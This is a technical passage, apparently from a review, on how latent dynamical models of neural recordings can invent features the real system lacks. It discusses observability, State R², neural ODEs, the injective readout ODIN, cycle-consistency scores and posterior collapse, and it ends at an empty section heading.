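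The states $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ show why training favours the second latent. Both give $y=2$ at step 0, but at step 1 the first gives 1.44 and the second gives 1.6, so the model must start in the right state to predict the next output. Training adjusts the model using the errors at all time steps together, so the error at step 1 moves the starting state from $(2,0)$ towards $(1,1)$, even though the output at step 0 was already correct.

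The same trick works for many other systems. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studies Koopman eigenfunctions, which are functions of a system's state that the dynamics multiply by a constant at each step. In our example, $z$ is an eigenfunction with the constant 0.8. Powers of an eigenfunction are also eigenfunctions, with the constant raised to the same power, so $z^2$ has the constant 0.64 and $z^3$ has 0.512. A linear model can therefore reproduce any polynomial in $z$ by adding one latent for each power.

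Some readouts would need infinitely many latents. If the measured signal were $e^z$, which is 2.72 at $z=1$, the power series would give 2 with a constant and one latent, 2.5 with two latents, 2.67 with three and 2.71 with four. Each new latent improves the fit, so a researcher who chose the model with the best reconstruction would keep adding latents even though the system has only one variable.

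Monfared and colleagues regard such extra variables as useful. In one of their examples, a nonlinear system of two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, becomes a linear system of three when $x_1^2$ is treated as a separate variable, and prediction then requires only multiplication. By this standard, $w_2$ corresponds to something in the real system, the quantity $z^2$. But the model makes $w_2$ independent of $w_1$, so it allows states such as $(2,0)$, which are impossible in the real system because $z$ determines $z^2$.

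### Hidden now and hidden for good

In matrix form, the two-latent model multiplies its state by $A$ at each step and reads out with $C$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The null space of the readout $C$ is the set of directions that $C$ sends to zero. Here it is the direction $(1,-1)$, in which one latent rises by as much as the other falls, as in the move from $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$.

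A change in the null space has no effect on the present output but can affect later ones. Control theory, the engineering study of systems with inputs and outputs, has a separate term for whether it ever does. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its state. For a linear system with two latents, the test is to stack $C$ on top of $CA$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

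The determinant is $0.64 - 0.8 = -0.16$. Since this is not zero, two outputs in a row determine both latents. Writing $y_0$ and $y_1$ for those outputs, the first latent at step 0 is

$$w_1 = \frac{y_1 - 0.64\,y_0}{0.16} = \frac{1.44 - 1.28}{0.16} = 1$$

Dividing by 0.16 magnifies any measurement error about six times. If the two latents faded at more similar rates, the divisor would be smaller and the magnification larger. Noise can therefore make a latent almost impossible to estimate accurately, even when it is observable in theory.

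Now add a latent $w_3$ with a weight of zero in the readout, like the idle fourth latent in the model of twelve neurons, and suppose that it does not influence $w_1$ or $w_2$. The outputs then carry no information about $w_3$, however long the sequence, and the loss does not depend on it. Training therefore favours neither adding nor removing such a latent, and $w_3$ keeps the behaviour its random starting weights gave it unless the modeller adds a separate penalty on large weights.

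| Change to the latents | Effect on the present output | Effect on later outputs | Response of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $w_1$ and $w_2$ together | Yes | Yes | Rewards or penalises it at once |
| Raise $w_1$ and lower $w_2$ equally | None | Yes | Rewards it if later predictions improve |
| Change $w_3$ | None | None | Indifferent |

A researcher could use the observability test to find and delete $w_3$, but not $w_2$, which passes the test because the model uses it.

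The literature does not always distinguish these cases. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, an earlier version of the toolkit paper by Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, argues that training penalizes invented features that show in the predicted activity, and so gives models an incentive to invent features that do not affect the predictions. This explains why invented features stay hidden, but not why they arise, because a feature that never affected any prediction would not reduce the training loss. The published version makes the more careful claim that a model can invent features without a penalty only if some changes in its latents have little or no effect on the predicted rates.

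Versteeg and colleagues (2023) found signs of hidden but useful latents in trained models. They simulated twelve neurons whose log firing rates were linear functions of a three-variable system, then fitted models with linear readouts and 3, 5, 8 or 10 latents. Three latents were enough to represent the system exactly, but models with more gave the best reconstructions. To estimate how many latent dimensions reached the output, they measured each readout's effective rank, the number of directions a matrix uses significantly. This averaged 3.74 in the models with ten latents, so about six of the ten dimensions had little or no effect on the predicted log rates at any given moment.

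Completely unused latents could not have improved the fit, so the extra dimensions probably helped through the dynamics, as $w_2$ does. They might also have helped by making the network easier to train, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

A latent that barely affects a model's output can still reflect the real system. Some recurrent networks trained on tasks keep most of their activity in directions that their output barely uses, a pattern that *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* calls "oblique". If a brain circuit worked this way, a faithful model of it would also need latents with little effect on the output. One therefore has to compare a latent with the real system to decide whether it is invented.

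### A score for invented features

When the real latents are known, State R² makes this comparison. It takes the true latents $z$ and finds the linear map, with matrix $A$ and offset $b$, that best predicts the model's latents $\hat z$. (This $A$ has nothing to do with the dynamics matrix above.) It then averages the share of variance explained over the model's latents, giving more weight to those that vary more:

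$$\text{State } R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \text{Var}(\hat z_i)\,R^2\big(\hat z_i,\,(Az+b)_i\big)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(\hat z_i)}$$

State R² predicts the inferred latents from the true ones, so it measures how well the true latents account for everything in the model. A score that predicted in the opposite direction would not detect invented features. In the worked example, it would be 1 even though the model invented $w_2$, because we can recover $z$ perfectly from $w_1$ and $w_2$ by ignoring $w_2$.

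State R² measures how well the true latents predict the model's latents, so it cannot detect variables that the model omits. If a system has three variables and a model captures only one of them, the true latents predict that one perfectly and State R² is 1. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) therefore warn that a high State R² is evidence of accurate latents only if the model also reconstructs well, since poor reconstruction reveals missing variables. A low State R² reveals extra variables.

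Even then, State R² depends on the trials used to compute it. In the worked example, it is 0.97 over the first ten values of the trial that starts at $z=1$, although half of the model's latents are surplus. The score is high because $z$ and $z^2$ fall together, so a linear function of one predicts the other well. If we keep the model and its rules the same but add an equal number of trials that start at $z=-1$, the linear prediction fails and State R² drops to 0.75.

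The score also depends on the units of the latents. An invertible linear map of the latents leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged but can change a lower one. In the trials with both starting points, dividing $w_2$ by 10 and multiplying its readout weight by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises State R² from 0.75 to 0.997. Multiplying $w_2$ by 10 instead lowers State R² to 0.03. A small drop in State R² can therefore hide a substantial invented feature, and comparisons between models are safest when their latents have similar scales.

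The linear map causes another difficulty. If a model had a single latent equal to $z + z^2$, that latent would add no feature that the real system lacks, because for positive $z$ it is just $z$ on a stretched scale, but State R² would still be below 1. Versteeg and colleagues (2026) caution that some measures can misclassify such harmless nonlinear distortion as extra features. They also warn against ignoring distortion altogether, since the shape of a network's activity can reflect a different solution to the task.

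### Recurrent networks and neural differential equations

State R² first appeared in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022), in which Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath compared two ways of modelling dynamics. They simulated ten neurons driven by the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic set of equations with three variables. They cut the spikes into 1,600 segments of 70 time steps and trained models on 1,280 of them. Every model had a linear readout and an encoder that supplied only the starting state, but the models differed in the learned rule that produced the rest of the sequence.

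In some models the rule was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network that computes each new state directly from the last one. In the others it was a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a separate network computes how fast the state is changing and the model adds that change to the current state.

The GRU needed 10 latents to reconstruct the activity as well as a neural ODE did with three, the true number. Its latents also matched the real system less well. The best State R² for any GRU was 0.69, in a model with 50 latents, while the neural ODE with three latents reached 0.94. So even in the best GRU, the true state could not account for 31% of the variance in the latents, at least not linearly. (The GRU's equations keep pulling its latents into the range from −1 to 1, so some of this variance may be bending and not invention.)

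To find the source of the extra variance, the group examined the fixed points, the states that a system's dynamics leave unchanged. Around these points, the large GRUs had far more directions in which activity decayed than the real system had. The encoder could therefore place the starting state far from the region where the real system moves, and the surplus activity would decay over the following steps. In plots, this decay appears as tails leading into the true pattern. The extra directions helped the model because the encoder could choose the starting state less precisely, but they correspond to nothing in the Arneodo system.

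The GRU needed so many latents because adding latents is the only way to give it more adjustable numbers. A GRU with $D$ latents has three $D\times D$ weight matrices and three sets of $D$ offsets, or 36 adjustable numbers when $D=3$, which is very few for a chaotic system. A neural ODE can use a network of any size to compute the rate of change from the current state. The group used 128 intermediate units, which gives 899 adjustable numbers with the same three latents.

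To test this explanation, the group removed parts of the neural ODE one at a time. Replacing the network inside it with the simpler update of a basic recurrent network badly reduced its accuracy on firing rates, as did making it predict the next state from scratch instead of adding a change to the current one. Training on the whole sequence at once, instead of starting with short stretches, made little difference. These tests explain why recurrent networks fit poorly with few latents, but they don't directly show why models invent latent features, because the group reported only firing-rate accuracy for the altered models.

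Neural ODEs kept their advantage in five further simulations, including two with ten real variables and 100 neurons. However, their State R² on the Arneodo data gradually declined as the number of latents rose above three, and models with ten latents tended to develop fading oscillations that the real systems lacked.

The relation between model size and invented features varies between systems. On two other chaotic systems, the Rössler and Lorenz attractors, the State R² of GRUs rose with the number of latents before levelling off, probably because the small models could not fit the data at all. A model can have a low State R² because it has invented features or because it has not yet captured the real pattern, so the score is hard to interpret until the model fits well.

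The Lorenz data also show how reconstruction can lead a researcher to use too many latents. For the other two systems, the neural ODE's likelihood score improved little beyond three latents, which would have suggested the right number. For the Lorenz system, models with five and ten latents scored substantially better than those with three. The group suspects that chaos is responsible. A small error in the starting state grows about threefold per unit of time in the Lorenz system, compared with about 1.3-fold in the Arneodo system and 1.1-fold in the Rössler system. Extra latents may let a model correct such errors before they spread. If so, they improve the score by compensating for the encoder's mistakes, and a better score does not show how many variables the real system has.

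### Thirty-five models of a three-bit memory

Versteeg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of size more systematically in the toolkit paper. They first trained a network to remember three bits. It received positive and negative pulses on three channels and had to report the sign of the latest pulse on each. Networks trained on this task usually organise their activity as a cube, with a stable resting state at each of the eight corners, one for each possible memory. They then generated spikes from the trained network's units and fitted neural ODEs to them with 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 or 64 latents, training five models of each size from different random starting weights.

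Models with two latents underfitted and missed parts of the true firing rates, while models with eight reconstructed them much better. As the number of latents rose further, reconstruction levelled off while State R² steadily declined. The group also found that small models underfitted in simulations of other tasks, and that large ones learned latent features the simulated system lacked.

They also ranked individual directions in the latents by how much of the variance each one carried. The true latents predicted the eighth direction fairly well in a model with eight latents, but poorly in a model with 32. Since State R² gives more weight to directions with more variance, invented features in low-variance directions like this one lower it only slightly.

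The group also estimated how quickly two nearly identical states would move apart or together in each model, and compared this with the real network. The closest matches were models of intermediate size, with 8 to 16 latents. In this range, reconstruction had stopped improving and State R² was starting to fall. Choosing the smallest model with near-maximal reconstruction would therefore have been reasonable on this task, but it would have worked less well for the Lorenz data, where reconstruction kept improving past the true number of variables.

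These conditions favoured the models. They received the true input pulses, which a neuroscientist would rarely have. A model that must infer its inputs can go wrong in other ways. The readout also had the right form, because the simulated log firing rates were linear functions of the network's activity.

This problem also affects models other than neural ODEs. *When predict can also explain* (2024) reports that hidden Markov models, which jump between a limited number of hidden states, can have high co-smoothing scores and still have arbitrary extra dynamics.

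### The wrong memory code

The extra latent features mostly added clutter in the three-bit task, but they changed the scientific conclusion in the toolkit's phase-coded memory task, where LFADS's latents suggested a rate code instead of the true phase code.

The simulated network had to produce an oscillation shifted by $0.2\pi$ from an outside rhythm after one stimulus and by $1.2\pi$ after the other, so the two correct outputs were half a cycle apart. Its activity traced a ring after either stimulus. The two rings overlapped, and the activity differed mainly in where it was on the ring at a given moment. The group used this network to simulate 600 neurons that fired about twice a second, as cells in the hippocampus do, and fitted LFADS models of increasing size to their activity.

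The latents and firing rates had the same structure in the real network but not in the fitted models. The models' inferred latents separated the two stimuli, as a rate code would, but their predicted firing rates did not. The separation must therefore have been mostly in directions that the readout passed on weakly or not at all. It may have served as a label for the stimulus, which the model used to continue the right oscillation. That would make it a useful hidden latent like $w_2$, but the group did not test this.

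As the models grew, their reconstruction improved but their State R² fell slightly. Even the best model captured only 77% of the variance in the true firing rates, so the models missed real structure as well as adding false structure. Whether false structure is harmful depends less on its share of the variance than on whether it affects the question being asked. Here its share was small, but it concerned how the network stores a memory, which the models were meant to reveal.

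### What makes invention more likely

Spare latents allow a model to learn features that the real system lacks, but they do not always cause it to. Extra latents add little when the rest of the model can already describe the data. The risk is greatest when some part of the model is too simple, because the latents then have to compensate for it.

The GRU is one example, since its dynamics can become more complex only if it has more latents. Something similar can happen when a model has no separate way to represent differences between trials. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* (Shah, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that LFADS fits recordings very well but that its dynamics are complex, with several stable states. Adding an input that stays constant within each trial made simpler dynamics possible.

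A readout that is too simple also makes the latents more complex. In the worked example, the model could have avoided the second latent by using nonlinear dynamics. A single latent $w = z + z^2$ with the linear readout $y = w$ fits perfectly if the model can learn the nonlinear rule that takes 2 to 1.44 and 1.44 to 1.0496. But if we record two neurons, one following $z$ and the other $z^2$, their activities trace a parabola when plotted against each other. A linear readout of one latent can only produce a straight line, so the model needs a second latent, however complex its dynamics are.

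Real neurons may well present this problem, since their firing rates cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) simulated it with twelve neurons whose responses to the three Arneodo variables ranged from nearly linear to nearly on–off. With three latents, a model with a linear readout had a mean State R² of 0.70, and it needed many more latents to reach its best reconstruction. When the group replaced the linear readout with a small neural network, State R² at three latents rose to 0.89.

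This suggests using flexible parts and as few latents as possible. The right number is hard to find from recordings alone, but experiments that disturb the system may help. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) fitted models with one to four latents to a simulated neuron with two variables, and its selection procedure picked the model with two latents. The training data included random interventions that set the latents directly, which would reveal what happens in states like $(2,0)$ that the undisturbed system never visits.

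Without such data, researchers often give a model too many latents, which carries an added risk when the readout is flexible. In Versteeg and colleagues' simulation, the State R² of models with a neural-network readout fell quickly once they had more than three latents.

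## Does forcing every latent to affect the output solve the problem?

In simulations by Versteeg and colleagues (2023), models with a flexible readout recovered the true latents well when they had the right number of latents, but poorly when they had too many. They attributed the poor recovery to the readout. An ordinary neural network need not be injective, so training can add latents that are not visible in the current output. They proposed a readout that is both flexible and injective, so that every change in the latents changes the predicted rates.

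To see what this would achieve, suppose that a model fits perfectly, so that $\hat g(\hat z_t) = g(z_t)$ at every moment. If $\hat g$ is injective, we can undo it:

$$\hat z_t = \hat g^{-1}\big(g(z_t)\big)$$

The inferred latents are then a function of the true latents at the same moment. This rules out, for example, the model of the one-bit circuit that stores past switches. The real circuit returns to the same state after going up and back down, so the model's latents must also return to their earlier values. But the equation still allows many functions, including ones that add extra latents such as $z^2$. And because the true latents enter only through $g(z_t)$, the inferred latents can contain only information that is present in the recorded neurons' activity at that moment.

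### A readout that runs in both directions

Versteeg and colleagues named their model ODIN, for "ordinary differential equation autoencoder with injective nonlinear readout". It models the dynamics with a neural ODE, as in their earlier work. The readout turns the latents into firing rates in three steps.

1. **Pad.** Add zeros to the latent state until it has one number per neuron. Three latents and twelve neurons require nine zeros. (The model therefore cannot have more latents than there are neurons.)
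2. **Update.** Pass the padded state $u$ through a small neural network $m$ and add a tenth of the result, $u_{k+1} = u_k + 0.1\,m(u_k)$. Do this 20 times with the same network.
3. **Exponentiate.** Treat the final numbers as log firing rates and convert them to rates.

A linear readout needs two latents for two neurons whose log rates are $z$ and $z^2$, as explained earlier, but ODIN needs only one. When $z=0.8$, padding gives $(0.8,\,0)$. If the network has learned to return zero for the first number and half the first number's square for the second, each update adds $0.1\times0.32 = 0.032$ to the second. After 20 updates the state is $(0.8,\,0.64)$, and the rates are 2.23 and 1.90.

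Running the readout backwards means subtracting the updates one at a time and then dropping the padding. ODIN also does this when it infers latents from spikes. Its encoder first produces one number per neuron, and the reverse pass converts those numbers into the starting latent state.

In the example, the reverse pass recovers 0.8 exactly, because the updates depend only on the first number and never change it. In general the reverse pass is approximate, because it computes each update from the state after the update instead of the state before. If the network returned its input, a forward step would add a tenth of 1 to get 1.1, and the reverse step would subtract a tenth of 1.1 to get 0.99. After 20 steps in each direction, 1 would come back as 0.82. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that ODIN simplifies. The original method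 repeats the subtraction with the latest estimate each time, which here gives 0.99, then 1.001, then 0.9999.

The forward readout can be injective even when the reverse pass is inaccurate. Injectivity depends on how strongly the updates vary from one state to another. Let $r(u)$ be the update added to state $u$. If two different states $a$ and $b$ ended in the same place, then $a + r(a) = b + r(b)$, so the updates would differ by exactly as much as the states do. Behrmann and colleagues rule this out by requiring the difference between two updates to be at most a fixed fraction $L<1$ of the difference between the states. The update $r(u) = -u$ violates this requirement and sends every state to zero.

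ODIN does not enforce the limit, so its readout is only approximately injective. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) mention ways to guarantee injectivity, such as restricting the network's weights, but they relied instead on taking a moderate number of small steps. When they ran trained readouts forwards and then backwards, the recovered latents matched the originals with an average $R^2$ of 0.997 for models with three latents and 0.988 for models with ten.

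### Seventy-five models of one chaotic system

The group tested ODIN on the simulation described earlier, in which the three-variable Arneodo system drives twelve neurons. They trained 75 models, using three kinds of readout, five different numbers of latents and five random seeds. With three latents, mean State R² was 0.93 for ODIN, 0.70 for a linear readout and 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. The group describes ODIN and the ordinary network as similar at this size. With more than three latents, ODIN's State R² stayed high, while the ordinary network's fell quickly.

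A simpler remedy might be to penalise large weights in the ordinary network, which would discourage unnecessary complexity. The group tried 100 models with penalties of different strengths, and stronger penalties tended to make the latents worse. They also varied the size of the readout. Every ODIN model they tried that reconstructed the data well also had good latents, but this was not true of the models with ordinary networks. If this held generally, a neuroscientist could choose among ODIN models by reconstruction alone.

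This result may not hold generally, because the simulation's real readout was injective, as the remedy assumes and as the fitted readout was supposed to be. Each simulated neuron's rate rose steadily with a weighted sum of the three variables, and twelve such sums are more than enough to determine three numbers.

Injectivity may not be the only reason ODIN did better than the ordinary network, because ODIN also uses the readout's reverse pass to set the starting state. To check, the group replaced the readout with an invertible neural network of a different design, which mixes and rescales its inputs in exactly reversible ways. The results were similar, and State R² again stayed stable as latents were added. This supports the group's view that injectivity made the difference, though the results for both designs come from one simulated system. The group preferred ODIN's readout because the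 alternative's hidden layers can be no larger than the number of neurons, so its flexibility depends on how many neurons were recorded.

For linear readouts, the group measured the departure from injectivity by effective rank, which averaged 3.74 in the ten-latent models described earlier. A linear readout is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ give the strength with which it passes on each of a set of independent directions in the latents. The effective rank is

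$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

A matrix with three equal singular values and a fourth equal to zero has an effective rank of 3. Raising the fourth to a tenth of the others increases the effective rank only to 3.34, while the ordinary rank rises to 4.

However, effective rank depends on the units of the latents. If a readout has three equal singular values, and one latent is rescaled to vary ten times as much while its weights are divided by ten, the output stays the same but the effective rank drops from 3 to 2.34. A low effective rank shows that some directions have small weights, but calculating how much those directions affect the rates also requires knowing how far the latents move along them.

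### Fewer latents for a monkey's motor cortex

On the recordings of the monkey reaching through a virtual maze, ODIN with 10 latents had a co-smoothing score of 0.333 bits per spike. A model with a linear readout and 25 latents scored 0.287, and LFADS with 10 latents scored 0.237. With 100 latents, however, LFADS did better than ODIN.

Since nobody knows the true latents, Versteeg and colleagues (2023) used the number of latents needed for a good score as their main measure of interpretability. ODIN did well by this measure, but the ordinary neural-network readout did about as well, so the gain over the linear model probably comes from making the readout nonlinear rather than injective.

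Having few latents doesn't make them faithful either, because a flexible readout can take over complexity that would otherwise appear in the latents. In the extreme case, a single latent could take a different value at every moment of every recorded trial, and a flexible enough readout, even an injective one, could map each value to the right firing rates.

The 100-latent model's higher score is equally hard to interpret. Those latents could include real variables that ODIN missed, or they could compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, as the extra latents in the Lorenz simulations seem to have done.

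### Recovering the latents from the output

Unlike State R², a test of injectivity needs no knowledge of the real system. Versteeg and colleagues introduced one called cycle-consistency. They take a trained model and train a second network, $h$, to work out the inferred latents $\hat z$ from the predicted log rates $\log\hat y$. The score is the share of variance it recovers:

$$\tilde z = h(\log \hat y), \qquad \text{cycle-consistency} = R^2(\tilde z, \hat z)$$

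If two latent states produce the same rates, no network can determine from the rates which state the model was in, so the score falls below 1. Among models with ten latents on the Arneodo data, ODIN consistently scored higher than the ordinary network.

A readout can pass this test by giving a latent a tiny effect. Suppose a latent has a standard deviation of 1 and changes one neuron's log rate by only 0.01 times its value. Without noise, $h$ can recover the latent perfectly by multiplying by 100. The group therefore added random noise to the log rates after training $h$, at several levels between 0.01 and 0.5. With noise of 0.05, multiplying by 100 produces an error of 5 in a latent that varies by 1, and $R^2$ drops to −24. For a latent with a weight of 1, the same noise would only lower $R^2$ to 0.9975. ODIN's scores fell less under noise than those of the ordinary network.

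The toolkit that Versteeg and colleagues (2026) published includes a simpler, linear version for models whose log rates are linear in the latents. It fits a linear map from the latents to the predicted log rates, discards directions that account for less than 1% of the variance, and inverts what is left to regenerate the latents $\tilde z$. The score is

$$R^2_{\text{cycle}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i(\hat z_i-\tilde z_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i(\hat z_i-\bar z_i)^2}$$

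where $\bar z_i$ is the mean of latent $i$, the weights $w_i$ are proportional to each latent's variance, and both sums also run over all moments in the data.

Across the 35 models of the three-bit memory, this score had a strong linear relation with State R², and both were lower in larger models. A neuroscientist could have used it to rank those models by faithfulness without access to the true latents, which no score of the output alone had made possible. But the models all came from one family and differed mainly in size, and the simulated log rates were linear in the true latents, as the score assumes. These results give no reason to expect a score of, say, 0.9 to mean the same thing for a real recording. The 2026 paper warns that the linear score can mislead when the readout is nonlinear, and recommends using it as one diagnostic among several.

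The toolkit paper also notes that a network may learn a readout that is injective on the data even if its design doesn't enforce this, and that one can use cycle-consistency to check whether it has.

### When the readout ignores the latents

Non-injective readouts also cause posterior collapse, which looks like the opposite of feature invention. The readout of a VAE learns to produce good output without using the latents. A VAE starts with an assumed distribution for its latents, called the prior, and narrows it for each data point to a distribution of likely values, called the posterior. If the posterior equals the prior for every data point, the latents carry no information about the data.

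Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that this happens exactly when the probability of the data does not depend on the latents. The proof is short. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z\mid x) \propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$$

so if $p(x\mid z)$ is the same for every $z$, it drops out and leaves the prior. If it varies with $z$, the posterior must differ from the prior.

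In one example, 5,000 data points come from two well-separated clusters. The model has a latent label with two values and a readout flexible enough to produce any distribution. Under one setting of the parameters, each value of the label corresponds to a different cluster. Under another, both values produce the same mixture of the two clusters, so the label carries no information about which cluster a point belongs to. Both settings fit the whole data set equally well and reach the highest possible likelihood.

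Like ODIN, the group's solution uses an injective readout. It passes the latents through an invertible network, pads the result with zeros and passes it through a second invertible network. Each network computes the slope of a convex function. In one dimension, the slope of a strictly convex curve always increases, so no two points have the same slope. The table compares this design with a standard VAE. A latent counts as active if its inferred mean varies noticeably across data points.

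| Data | Active latents, standard VAE | Active latents, injective | Test log-likelihood, standard VAE | Test log-likelihood, injective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 10% | 100% | −258.8 | −242.3 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 2% | 100% | −862.1 | −820.3 |
| Yahoo (text) | 0% | 80% | −519.7 | −519.5 |
| Yelp (text) | 0% | 70% | −635.9 | −634.2 |

On images, the injective model also had a better likelihood, so comparing likelihoods would have favoured it. On the Yahoo text, the two models' likelihoods were almost identical, even though one used none of its latents and the other used most of them. The text models also receive the preceding words and can predict the next word fairly well from those alone. On Yelp, a method with only 20% of its latents active had the best likelihood, −631.0.

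Injectivity prevents exact collapse, but noise can bring a model close to it. Suppose a latent with a prior variance of 1 affects a single measurement with weight 0.1, and the measurement has noise of variance 1. The readout is injective, but the posterior variance is $1/(1+0.1^2) = 0.99$, so the measurement barely reduces our uncertainty about the latent. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple linear model, using an inference method that avoids the approximations of a VAE. As they increased the noise, the posterior moved towards the prior until it collapsed.

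A latent can affect the output without being faithful. Wang and colleagues call a latent "identifiable" if the probability of the data depends on it at all, a much weaker condition than the identifiability discussed earlier. They note that their model as a whole may still be non-identifiable.

### Injective and still wrong

The 2026 toolkit paper calls injectivity "necessary but not sufficient to rule out invented features". It is not sufficient partly because, as the paper notes, an invented latent can affect the firing rates too slightly for spikes to reveal it. If a model's log rate is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the expected Poisson loss rises by about $\lambda\delta^2/2$, where $\lambda$ is the true rate. For a neuron that fires 0.1 spikes per time bin, an error of 0.01 in the log rate raises the expected loss by only 0.000005 per bin. A latent with an effect this small reduces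 the overall loss if it improves later predictions even slightly.

Limiting the updates more strictly would help somewhat. With the fraction $L$ defined above, 20 updates can shrink the difference between two latent states by a factor of at most $1/(1-L)^{20}$. This is about 8 for $L=0.1$ and about a million for $L=0.5$, although the readout is injective in both cases. Even with a strict limit, a latent could vary by only 0.01, with the dynamics amplifying it when needed. Such a latent would hardly affect the toolkit's cycle-consistency score, which weights latents by their variance.

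An invented latent can also affect the output. For the two neurons discussed above, whose log rates follow $z$ and $z^2$, a model can use two latents, $w_1=z$ and $w_2=z^2$, each driving one neuron. The readout copies the latents to the log rates unchanged, so it is injective. Reconstruction is perfect and cycle-consistency is 1, with or without discarding weak directions, yet the model has two separate variables where the real system has one. On trials that start at $z=1$ and $z=-1$, State R² is 0.75, as it was in the earlier example. ODIN can represent these data with one latent, but if given two, it can also learn this solution, which reconstructs the data equally well.

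Injectivity also does not determine the coordinates. If $g$ is injective and $h$ is invertible, then $g\circ h^{-1}$ is injective too, so requiring injectivity rules out none of the alternative models constructed in the section on identifiability. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* raises the same objection to autoencoders that search for simple equations.

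That 2026 paper points out that the resulting latents have no physical meaning without further analysis. It instead ties each coordinate of its own model to outside information about the system.

A nonlinear readout lets more latents produce the same log rates. If two injective linear readouts do so, their latents can differ only by a linear map, at least in the directions the data cover. With ODIN's nonlinear readout, the latents can also differ by a nonlinear stretch or bend. Such distortion lowers State R², so the theory doesn't guarantee ODIN's high score. In simulations of the Arneodo system, training found latents that were nearly a linear map of the true states, but it might not on other systems.

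Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by comparing features that survive a change of coordinates. A smooth invertible change preserves the number of fixed points and how quickly activity decays, grows or rotates very close to each one. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for models with three latents. The Arneodo system has three fixed points, and both ODIN and the linear model found them in roughly the right places. ODIN also captured the behaviour around all three, but the linear model missed the rotation around the central one, an error that a change of coordinates cannot explain. The ordinary network did about as well as ODIN, so with the true number of latents, a flexible readout mattered more than an injective one.

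### A pendulum seen only by its angle

Whether injectivity is necessary depends on what the recorded neurons show. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its velocity. For small swings, in suitable units,

$$\dot\theta = v, \qquad \dot v = -\theta$$

where the dot means rate of change. Suppose we measure only the angle. At the bottom of the swing the angle is 0 whether the pendulum is moving left or right, so the states $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ give the same output. The real readout is not injective, and its null space contains the velocity, which is a real variable.

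A model that copied the pendulum exactly would therefore fail the test. Over full swings, the angle and velocity have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so a linear map cannot predict the velocity from the angle. The toolkit's cycle-consistency would be 0.5 for this model, compared with 1 for the model with the surplus latent $z^2$.

If the angle is our only measurement, ODIN can have only one latent, because it cannot have more latents than measured variables. A single latent that follows a fixed smooth rule cannot swing back and forth, since at each value it can move in only one direction. The model would fit badly, so the researcher would at least have a sign that something was missing.

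With twelve neurons that all respond only to the angle, ODIN could have more latents, but the problem would remain. A perfect fit with an injective readout would make the latents a function of the angle, so the model could not predict the direction of the next swing. The model could fix this with the least increase in loss by including the velocity and giving it a tiny effect on the rates. At 0.1 spikes per bin, an effect of 0.01 on a neuron's log rate adds 0.000005 to the loss per bin, while predicting a swing in the wrong direction and getting the log rate wrong by 1 adds at least 0.037. The model would then keep a true latent the same way it can hide an invented one, and the noisy version of cycle-consistency would flag the true latent as suspicious.

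Such cases are common outside neuroscience. Ghanem, Demirkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Physics Informed Neural ODEs With Partial Measurements*, point out that an injective readout needs at least as many measurements as states, which is impossible when some states go unmeasured. They instead use known physics to narrow down the hidden states. Yıldız, Heinonen and Lähdesmäki (2019), in *ODE²VAE*, built a video model whose readout receives only position, while velocity determines how position changes. Their encoder infers position from the first frame but needs several frames to infer velocity. *Latent Neural ODEs with Sparse Bayesian Multiple Shooting* (2022) uses the same division into position and velocity, including for a pendulum.

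A better requirement for these systems is observability, which takes later outputs into account. *About identifiability and observability for a class of dynamical systems* (2024) recalls the classical result that a system is observable if the map from its state to its outputs and their rates of change is injective. The pendulum is observable because the angle and its rate of change are the whole state. In practice, noise makes the state harder to recover. If we measure the angle every 20 milliseconds with an error of 1 degree, the velocity estimated from two successive measurements has an error of about 70 degrees per second.

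*Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo, 2026) builds observability into the model by arranging the latents in a chain. The first latent is the output itself, and its rate of change equals the second latent plus a learned function of the first. The rate of change of the second involves the third in the same way, and so on. Anyone who knows the output over time can therefore work out each latent in turn. For a pendulum, the first two latents are the angle and the velocity.

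They tested the design on simulated cancer patients, predicting how tumour volume and body weight would respond to different treatments. Adding the chain to an otherwise identical neural ODE reduced the average error in estimated treatment effects from 0.53 to 0.17 for tumour volume and from 2.03 to 0.09 for body weight. Predicting the effects of interventions is a stricter test of how well the model represents the system than ordinary reconstruction, but accurate predictions do not show that each latent matches a real variable.

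Requiring observability instead of injectivity allows the pendulum's velocity, but it also allows the invented latent from the one-variable system with output $z+z^2$, since two successive outputs determine both $w_1$ and $w_2$. Injectivity would exclude both latents because the present output doesn't determine them, even though later outputs depend on them. We keep the velocity because we know how pendulums work, but for most brain areas nobody has comparable knowledge of the hidden variables.

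## Does predicting unseen data expose wrong latents?

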